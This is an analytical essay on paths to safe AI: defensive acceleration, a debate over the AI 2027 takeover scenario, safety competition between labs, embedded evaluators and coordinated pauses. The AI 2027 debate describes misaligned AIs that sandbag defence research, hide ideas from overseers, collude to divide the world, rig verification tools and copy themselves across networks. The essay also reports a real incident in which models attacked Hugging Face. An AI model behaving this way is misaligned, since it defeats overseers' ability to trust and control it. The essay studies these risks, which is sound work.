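Buterin argues that neither exception covers the computers that keep people alive. This is reasonable for the second exception, but the first is harder to dismiss. It is easy to write a rule that no outsider may take control of a pump, but not a rule that the pump should obey an engineer's instruction only if nobody has tricked her. His main evidence that software is getting safer is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that an AI research tool compiled for him. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

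The physical example is the microgrid, a neighbourhood's own solar panels and batteries under one controller. It normally stays connected to the national grid. When the grid fails, the controller cuts the connection and the neighbourhood runs on its own power, so an attacker who brings down the national grid doesn't also cut power to the local clinic.

Buterin wants people to have an AI on their own device that works for them and checks whether what they read is trustworthy. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone itself. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would then have an adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader. Getting such an adviser to everybody would take too long if AI develops quickly, so he would settle at first for giving one to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

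Many of these defences are public goods. They help even people who don't pay for them, so few companies can make money from them. Buterin has worked on several ways of funding them. In the latest, called deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects, and the system favours the models that agree best with the jurors. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable for damage if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and cloud companies, for example, a financial reason to secure their machines. A single country could pass such a law on its own, so this is one of the easier parts of his programme to start.

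### A d/acc world in 2035

In 2025, the nonprofit Foresight Institute tried to make these ideas concrete with the two scenarios in *AI Pathways*. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing researchers, economists and technologists, including Buterin. One scenario follows d/acc and the other follows what they call Tool AI, both to 2035. The institute describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

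Many of the milestones in the d/acc scenario concern ordinary services. Microgrids earn money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, and grid operators pay them to keep the supply stable. Software moves demand between the national grid, shared batteries and parked electric cars. Container farms and seed cooperatives add a reserve of local food without replacing large-scale farming. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets that test their claims.

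The scenario depends on the technology becoming cheaper and on local systems finding paying customers. In the story, the successful energy projects stay on the national grid and sell it services. This income pays for their batteries, and protection against blackouts is a by-product. This is a sensible answer to the problem of public goods, because people install the defence for the income. The scenario also includes a tension called resilience inequality. Only rich communities can afford several days of backup power, so attackers and disasters hit poor ones hardest.

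A reader commenting under the Foresight Institute announcement doubted some of the scenario's economics. He thought that batteries are still far too expensive for several days' storage, that container farms are very inefficient if they rely on artificial light, and that most scientists would rather specialise. The point about batteries is the most damaging, because a battery that trades electricity earns its income over a few hours, while a long blackout needs days of storage that would sit idle for most of the year. The market would therefore build short-term storage but not the longer-lasting storage that matters most after a serious attack.

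Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts questions tied to milestones in both scenarios. A competition for the best comments, with $5,000 in prizes, ended in November 2025, but forecasting remains open until 2030. The story ends in 2035, so its second half is left largely untested.

In the Tool AI scenario, developers scale up powerful but controllable systems, often narrow ones, and limit how far AI acts on its own. The hope is that such tools could deliver most of what people want from AGI, including scientific discoveries, without the risks. The scenario also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this future, at least in the near term. Erkers thinks many saw it as a stage that keeps the option of AGI open until society is better prepared.

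In the interview notes for the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), the two scenarios also differ in who is in charge. Tool AI gives priority to human oversight and democratic control, and d/acc to decentralised, defensive development. The larger difference here is that Tool AI depends on what rivals do. If one country limits itself to tools and another builds agents that do whole jobs, the first faces competitive pressure to follow. Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI scenario, told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the scenario needs liability, limits on access, outside guardrails and international cooperation. Under d/acc, a rival may still build agents, and the aim is to limit the damage they can do.

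### The test of 2026

Defence can stay ahead only if it takes fewer resources than attack or is in place before the attack comes. Defenders need strong tools before attackers have similar ones, and they must keep control of the AI they use. Advanced AI first tested these conditions in cyber security, because it became good at hacking well before it could do much harm with viruses or robots.

Developers can give defenders a head start by releasing a model in stages. Anthropic took a similar approach in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Trusted organisations can look for flaws in their own systems before the public gets access. Unlike a pause, this lets the developer continue its research, though it gives up sales. The head start lasts until somebody else offers an equally good model without restrictions.

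Attackers can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards, and Britain's AI Security Institute had recently found such models 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and still couldn't carry out the most serious kind of attack on the Chrome browser, so defenders had more than three months to prepare for those attacks. If K3's weakness is partly due to American models' refusals, those refusals also helped delay attackers.

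But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Even Anthropic, which has excellent engineers and its own models, was still working on its security at the end of November. A small hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade can't do much with a six-month head start. Because the bottleneck is in the hospital, a better frontier model may widen the gap between organisations that can keep up and those that can't, as the Foresight scenario expects for electricity.

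Whether defence is easier than attack depends on how the attack works. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker take full control. If its developer has a 99% chance of catching each flaw, the chance of catching them all is only 37%. Defence is easier when an attack has to get through many layers. K3 completed the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company in one attempt out of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, K3 would have had a 93% chance of getting through each one. Raising its chance of failure at each step from 7% to 14% would cut complete attacks from one in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. A network with many modest barriers can therefore be safer than a network with one very good barrier, even if attackers sometimes get through each of the modest ones.

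These evaluations measured how well models attack, and are much weaker evidence of how well the same models defend. A model that can exploit a flaw in an afternoon may still need a person to decide whether a fix would break something else. In a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Nora Ammann of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency discussed secure code and formal guarantees as ways to give defenders of critical systems an advantage. If a system's code has been proved correct, its owner doesn't have to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them each time a new model comes out. But rewriting old systems takes far longer than fixing their flaws one at a time.

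The third condition failed in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models that defenders most want are also the most able to carry out such attacks, and a company that uses one to repair its network has to give it access. Monitoring and narrow permissions reduce the danger, though OpenAI was still having trouble with both in September.

Staged access also fits badly with the decentralised half of d/acc. A private company decides who counts as a defender, so large banks and software firms are likely to get access before small towns and foreign charities. Opening the best models to everybody would be fairer but would give attackers access at the same time as defenders. A developer can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by widening access quickly once the most important flaws are fixed and by giving small organisations corrected software instead of the model itself.

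### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In the ending of *AI 2027* in which nobody slows down, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Buterin accepts the story's assumptions about technology but objects that everyone else's technology stands still. The same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that people in such a world would also have excellent air filters, instant virus tests and perhaps a wearable device that makes and injects treatments. If the strongest AI can cover the fields with solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and lamps in buildings.

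He doesn't claim that people would win easily, and he thinks a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter it, and that is easier to achieve than defeating it.

He names three conditions the defences depend on. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every other country's defences at once, and it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments hand their security to a single supplier, and that people are wrong to assume the other two can't be met.

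His conclusions conflict with several of the other paths. Merging companies, lengthening a lead and keeping the best models secret all leave one actor far ahead, and he thinks defence is unrealistic in that situation. He would rather spread capabilities widely and spend more effort on protecting potential victims than on pursuing attackers. If one careful company or country has a long lead and its own AI turns out to be misaligned, there are no other AIs capable of helping.

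Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that real events would probably be messier than a single clean attack, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that relying on one AI hegemon is dangerous. His main objection is that misaligned AIs would design the defences. In that ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal, so nobody can build the loyal phone adviser that Buterin describes. OpenBrain's misaligned AIs use their lead to merge with rival companies or drive them out of business before the filters and wearable devices arrive. A Chinese adviser wouldn't help either, because DeepCent's AIs are also misaligned and American leaders wouldn't trust one.

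Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion below the post. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could simply fail to invent it, or make a poor version. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all train their models with similar methods and data, since the models could then go wrong in the same way. He also thinks a superintelligence would choose a better method of attack than any that people can prepare for.

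Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubted that the AIs could hold back without giving themselves away. Staff at OpenBrain don't want to die, he argued, and they could ask an AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and treat a good idea that the AI missed as a warning sign. They could then train the AI to stop hiding ideas. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders can easily list ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and OpenAI doesn't adopt most of them, yet this doesn't convince the public that the company is evil. Similarly, an AI could run plenty of showy defence projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. A few employees would be suspicious, but not enough to shut it down.

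Lukas Finnveden, who was sceptical of Buterin's case overall, thought this comparison too gloomy. He argued that if nearly everyone at the company kept pressing for the defences, it would be more like the government and the whole of civil society pressing OpenAI, which would have an effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined leaders who trust their AI and worry about China and terrorists instead. The disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge are suspicious of their AI early enough. The July attack on Hugging Face has probably made some of them more suspicious.

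They also disagreed about whether the AIs would cooperate with each other. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to do so and divide the world between them. Davidson pointed out that any one of them could betray the rest to humans in return for a reward. People can offer such a deal through courts and contracts that they intend to keep, while an AI plotting a coup has already shown that it breaks promises. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce or even check a bargain with a superintelligence, and that any tool it gave them for checking would be rigged. Finnveden thought people were less than 50% likely to make a large enough offer, even if it would save them. Davidson's argument seems strongest for AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people, since people could still understand the evidence one AI gave against another.

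The size of the lead also matters. Kokotajlo expects a defender six months behind to lose, because the leading AI could think of an attack the defender hadn't considered or sabotage its countermeasures. Davidson thinks a six-month gap is tolerable, because building the factories and machines for a takeover would take years. Buterin earlier explained to 80,000 Hours how both can be right. If every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If the growth rate rises over time, a small lead becomes a large one.

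Suppose an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, and the follower is on the same path three months behind. Under this formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite at a finite date. A year before that date, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. Three months before, it is twice as capable, and one month before, four times. Real capability wouldn't become infinite, but the example shows how the follower's defences can lose value even though it stays only three months behind. A sudden discovery that only the leader has would be worse for the follower. Defence is therefore much more likely to work if takeoff takes years than if it takes months.

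Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had trustworthy AI. The leading companies were that close in the spring of 2026, before any intelligence explosion. But he expects the extra work of making AI safe to set a careful company back by more than three months, which would leave it too far behind to defend everyone with its trustworthy AI.

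Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario up to 2035, with a page on the defences people start building now and a few pages on how they later stop misaligned AIs that governments already trust. Buterin would have to specify who makes the advisers and when, and Kokotajlo expects him to run into trouble there. The Foresight scenario doesn't settle this, since its microgrids and food reserves would help people survive a bad year but wouldn't stop an army of robots. Kokotajlo said of France that a power grid that resists superintelligent hackers isn't enough if the country then loses the war.

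### Misuse and takeover

Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones at any time are not. Defensive acceleration similarly tends to work where attackers have weaker AIs than defenders. A criminal or terrorist who misuses AI usually has a model that is public, stolen or some months old, while companies and governments have better models, far more compute and the chance to prepare. Defences that work without anyone noticing an attack, such as filtered air and verified code, suit this case best because the attacker chooses the time and place. Export controls, staged access and good security at the laboratories help keep the attacker's model behind the defender's.

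The remaining difficulty is getting people to act. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the danger from superintelligence, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that after Covid, governments hadn't even shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. His complaint is fair, since much of what Buterin proposes for clean air needs no advanced AI and could have started years ago.

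In a misaligned takeover, the advantage shifts to the attacker, which has the strongest AI, may already run the networks and laboratories that the defence depends on, and can influence which defences people build. Nobody has shown how to protect a society from systems it relies on for protection. Building defences may still help while AIs are somewhat superhuman and not yet trusted with everything. Eli Lifland noted in the same exchange that an AI at this level might find it hard to stop people from discovering how to check whether AIs are aligned. Networks that resist hacking would also give a model like Agent-4 fewer places to copy itself, and a government that can make vaccines in weeks is harder to threaten. Each of these makes an early takeover attempt riskier for the AI, which gives people more time but doesn't make the AI any safer.

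Buterin does not offer defence as a substitute for slowing down. He said the most compelling critique he had received came from AI safety researchers, who warned that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He prefers to respond with liability rules, but if those aren't enough, he wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Nobody could authorise one chip without authorising them all, which would make it hard for armies to exempt themselves.

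Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do anything a supercomputer can about five years later. By July 2025 he was describing a treaty on the most advanced hardware as probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. Much of the secure hardware that would protect a power station from hackers would also help inspectors check compliance with such a treaty, so a country that invests in defence alone is also preparing for an agreement.

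## Competition that raises safety standards

Defences protect people whatever AI companies do. A frontier company can also try to change what its competitors do, without a law or an agreement, by adopting a safety practice that other people then press them to match. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, and its founders started the company partly to bring one about.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a form of competition in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses market-like pressure to spread it through the industry. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. If this competition works, Anthropic also lowers the risk from models it did not help build.

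### Who does the pressing

Amodei's most specific evidence is about recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hires tell him they chose it because of a particular practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that almost every time, the other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is plausible, because experienced researchers are scarce and losing them can hurt a company more than adopting the practice would. But the only evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account, and he runs the scheme. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

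Amodei says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete files or lie about its work, so companies have a reason to match any rival's practice that makes a model more reliable. But customers have little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a bioweapon with the model, because nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. A company that skips these safeguards can charge less for the same product and will probably gain customers.

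Insurers could also press companies to be safer by charging careless developers more, but premiums would cover only the losses a company can be made to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. A premium based on that loss would reflect only a tenth of the expected harm. Insurers might therefore get companies to copy each other's protections against data theft, but they would do much less to prevent catastrophes.

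Journalists and prosecutors give companies a reason to avoid safety failures. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This pressure works only on failures that become public, so it can also encourage companies to disclose less.

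Lawmakers have the strongest effect because they can require every company to follow a practice that one company has adopted, so its rivals can't undercut it by skipping the practice. The Decoder reported that Anthropic supported the frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois. A company that already follows a practice has a commercial reason to support such laws, because they make its rivals bear the same cost. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Even if the accusation is partly true, the laws could still make AI safer.

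### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are the best multi-year test of the idea. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A TIME profile of Amodei described the other two companies as following Anthropic's lead.

Governments then joined in. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later did the same. By the time METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not yet kept their promise. The twelve included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. California and New York now require large developers to publish a framework.

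It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. The first two rivals published before any government required them to, which fits a race to the top. Most of the others published after the Seoul summit, where they faced pressure from governments as well as competitors.

METR found that companies' safety policies have much in common. They set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond with information security, safeguards on released models and internal accountability. The shared outline shows that companies copied the form, but not that they test equally hard or would stop at the same point.

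A simple example shows when a company would copy a safety practice rather than just publish a document describing it. Suppose that appearing to follow the practice is worth 10 to the company, following it costs 6, and pretending to follow it by publishing the document costs 1. A company that pretends has a chance *q* of being caught, in which case it loses the 10 and another 10 in lawsuits and lost trust. Following the practice brings 10 − 6 = 4, while pretending brings 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* − 1 = 9 − 20*q*. The company follows the practice only if *q* is above 25%.

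If being seen to follow the practice is worth only 4, actually following it loses money however good the checks are. The company pretends if *q* is below about 21% and otherwise ignores the practice. Outside checks therefore lead companies to actually copy a practice only where staff, customers and others value it at more than it costs. For more expensive practices, checks can stop the pretending, but only a law or a conscientious management will get the company to adopt them.

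Companies have a mixed record of following their own documents. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, but in September its staff took far longer to deal with an urgent alert than its rules allowed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before ever having to apply it.

Writing frameworks into law may have made the legally binding versions weaker than the voluntary ones. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law alongside its own scaling policy, and he takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company has reason to promise less when it can be punished for breaking its published promises. The laws also codified the part of the practice that most leading developers had already adopted, and legislators in California and New York dropped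 the outside audits that would have raised *q*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei tried to supply the missing checks in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly models could misbehave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. It doesn't require halting training.

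Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed only to this first step, and the other two need other companies and governments.

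Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that this endorses no particular policy. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also made supportive statements. This is close to an ideal test of the race to the top, because one company went first without being forced and its main rival promised to match it within a day. The result depends on how much of the practice each company then carried out.

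On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations and let them describe the access they were given.

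That same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But the two already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice therefore doesn't meet the forum's condition about other business. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund evaluators or what they should see.

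The companies and the evaluators then argued about what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they worried that trade secrets would reach competitors. Three days later, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

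On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR fits the forum's conditions better than Accenture because it is a nonprofit and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money.

OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

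On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms differ a good deal (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
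| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish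 what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. During a takeoff, the most dangerous model is likely to be one that does research inside the company and has never been released. Apollo and METR partly fill this gap, since both will examine unreleased models or training in progress.

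The evaluators did win some protection. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may say when redactions weaken its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms make concealing a bad result riskier for OpenAI than it was before September.

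Within about two months OpenAI had copied the practice in a reduced form, and Anthropic's own version had shortcomings too. There is no public sign yet that xAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft has embedded evaluators with employee-like access. In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. The findings of these first assessments should give a better idea of whether the evaluators have enough of each.

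### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged to strengthen their internal controls and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which nobody can enforce. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. By the end of December, each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor whether models behave as intended in areas such as cyber security and biology. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

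The accord extended a form of outside checking to companies that had shown less interest in it, such as Meta and Nvidia. This counts in favour of the race to the top, because the practice reached them less than three weeks after Amodei's essay and under a president who opposes regulation. But the accord dropped the practice's most important feature, since a company can choose its own auditor and need not give that auditor the access an employee has.

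A weak common standard can also lead a company that has promised more to settle for less. OpenAI presented its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He still thinks the agreements are worth having because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and he hopes they will lead to more substantial ones.

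### What competitors may agree on

Amodei's second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wants governments to require this, but because laws take time, he thinks companies should start setting standards together now, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Embedded evaluators would let each company check that the others were keeping their commitments. The third step, the only one that involves international cooperation, is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In the meantime, he would keep China behind with chip controls and measures against theft and distillation.

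Antitrust law hinders the second step. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most joint projects between competitors, but they almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output. A good motive may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

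*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four possible grounds for a case against cooperating AI companies: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive commercial information. The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Testing each other's models for deception, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, takes nothing away from customers, and neither does telling each other about accidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. But if the same companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would get less than they would under competition, which looks much more like restricting output.

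Doubt about antitrust law can be enough to stop companies from cooperating on safety. Until 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Felstead proposes new guidance, or a law that would protect safety work as existing laws protect some joint research and information sharing.

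Lawfare, an American legal publication, treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case because it might be the most valuable form of cooperation and also carries the most legal risk. One leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Competitors that accepted such an offer might be taken to court.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the companies organise it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions for models that turn out to have dangerous abilities. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the next, developers agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they share one auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. The two middle versions carry most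 of the antitrust risk because they rest on an agreement between competitors. The other two don't need one, since companies either decide alone or follow the law.

This gives the race to the top an advantage over Amodei's second step. Anthropic could delay its next model in November without asking anybody, and a rival could follow just as freely. But neither company can promise the other anything, so whichever slows down first can only hope the other follows.

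### Does a careful company speed up the race?

A company has to be close to the front to set an example that rivals feel obliged to follow, and its presence there makes them hurry. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that he considers woefully inadequate.

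The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a new company must improve safety to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and every team's capability known to all, the risk of disaster is 42% with two teams and 53% with three. The third team brings the risk back to 42% only if it reduces the capability that every team must give up for full safety by about 30%, relative to the differences in capability between teams, or lowers the enmity between all the teams by about 30%. That is a lot for one company to achieve, though sharing an effective safety method that sacrifices little capability might be enough. The model assumes that the newcomer takes as much risk as any other team would in its position, so it overstates the risk from a company that would accept losing.

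Amodei replies that the technology was coming anyway. He thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, so the practical choice is who leads and how they behave. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the six-week delay in November is some evidence for that. But Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development is harder to dismiss now than when it was a small follower. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

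Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. Nobody has measured how quickly the influence would fade, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks when Anthropic was much smaller than it is today, which suggests the influence would fade fairly slowly.

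### Weak practices and loosened promises

Under this mechanism, rivals copy whatever the leading company does, including its compromises. When Anthropic accepts an evaluator with which it has other business, or keeps the right to approve a newcomer's report, a rival can do the same and call it normal practice. The phrase "embedded evaluator" already covers anything from METR's employee-like access to a six-week visit. Karpf objects more broadly that the companies shouldn't be allowed to police themselves at all, since they profit from low standards.

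Defenders can argue that strengthening a weak practice is easier than starting a new one. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and because evaluators have the right to describe their working conditions, outsiders can compare companies. The history of safety frameworks only partly supports this argument. The frameworks spread and became law, but Anthropic's, which started the process, no longer contains its strongest promise.

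Commercial pressure can loosen other promises too. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never done this, and the wording lets it decide whether a rival qualifies. Altman's pledge of employee-level access shrank within two months, but it was specific enough for former staff, journalists and researchers to show exactly how far the company had fallen short.

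Amodei now accepts that voluntary action is not enough. His November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the reports would constrain an uncooperative company, because he can't see how to specify one that xAI or Meta couldn't game. Evaluators with real access would make gaming harder, so the weakness of the first agreements matters for the law too.

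### Companies abroad

Most of the pressures behind a race to the top are weaker on Chinese developers. Their researchers are less likely to be considering jobs at Anthropic, American journalists and courts have little influence over them, and many of their customers choose their models because they are cheap. As of 2025, few leading Chinese companies had published safety test results. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Safety practices are easy to portray as a weapon against China when their advocates also call for tighter chip controls.

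Some safety practices have spread across borders. Companies in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada published safety frameworks after 2023, though their governments are on good terms with the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These rules apply to any foreign company that sells such a model in Europe, so Chinese developers who want European customers have a reason to comply even if they have no interest in following Anthropic's example.

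Keeping Chinese companies behind, as Amodei proposes, would limit the damage a less careful developer could do while the lead lasts, but it would give that developer no reason to become more careful.

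## How likely scenario writers think these paths are

The chance that companies or governments take a path to safe AI is separate from the chance that it ends well if they do. The two are easy to confuse. Hamamoto, who explained AI 2040 to business readers in July 2026, first gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He corrected himself in October. The authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and 42% is one author's estimate of the chance of a great future if somebody attempts it.

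### The odds in AI 2040

That author is Eli Lifland, who compared the plans in a supplement to AI 2040 called *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reported these figures in October:

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
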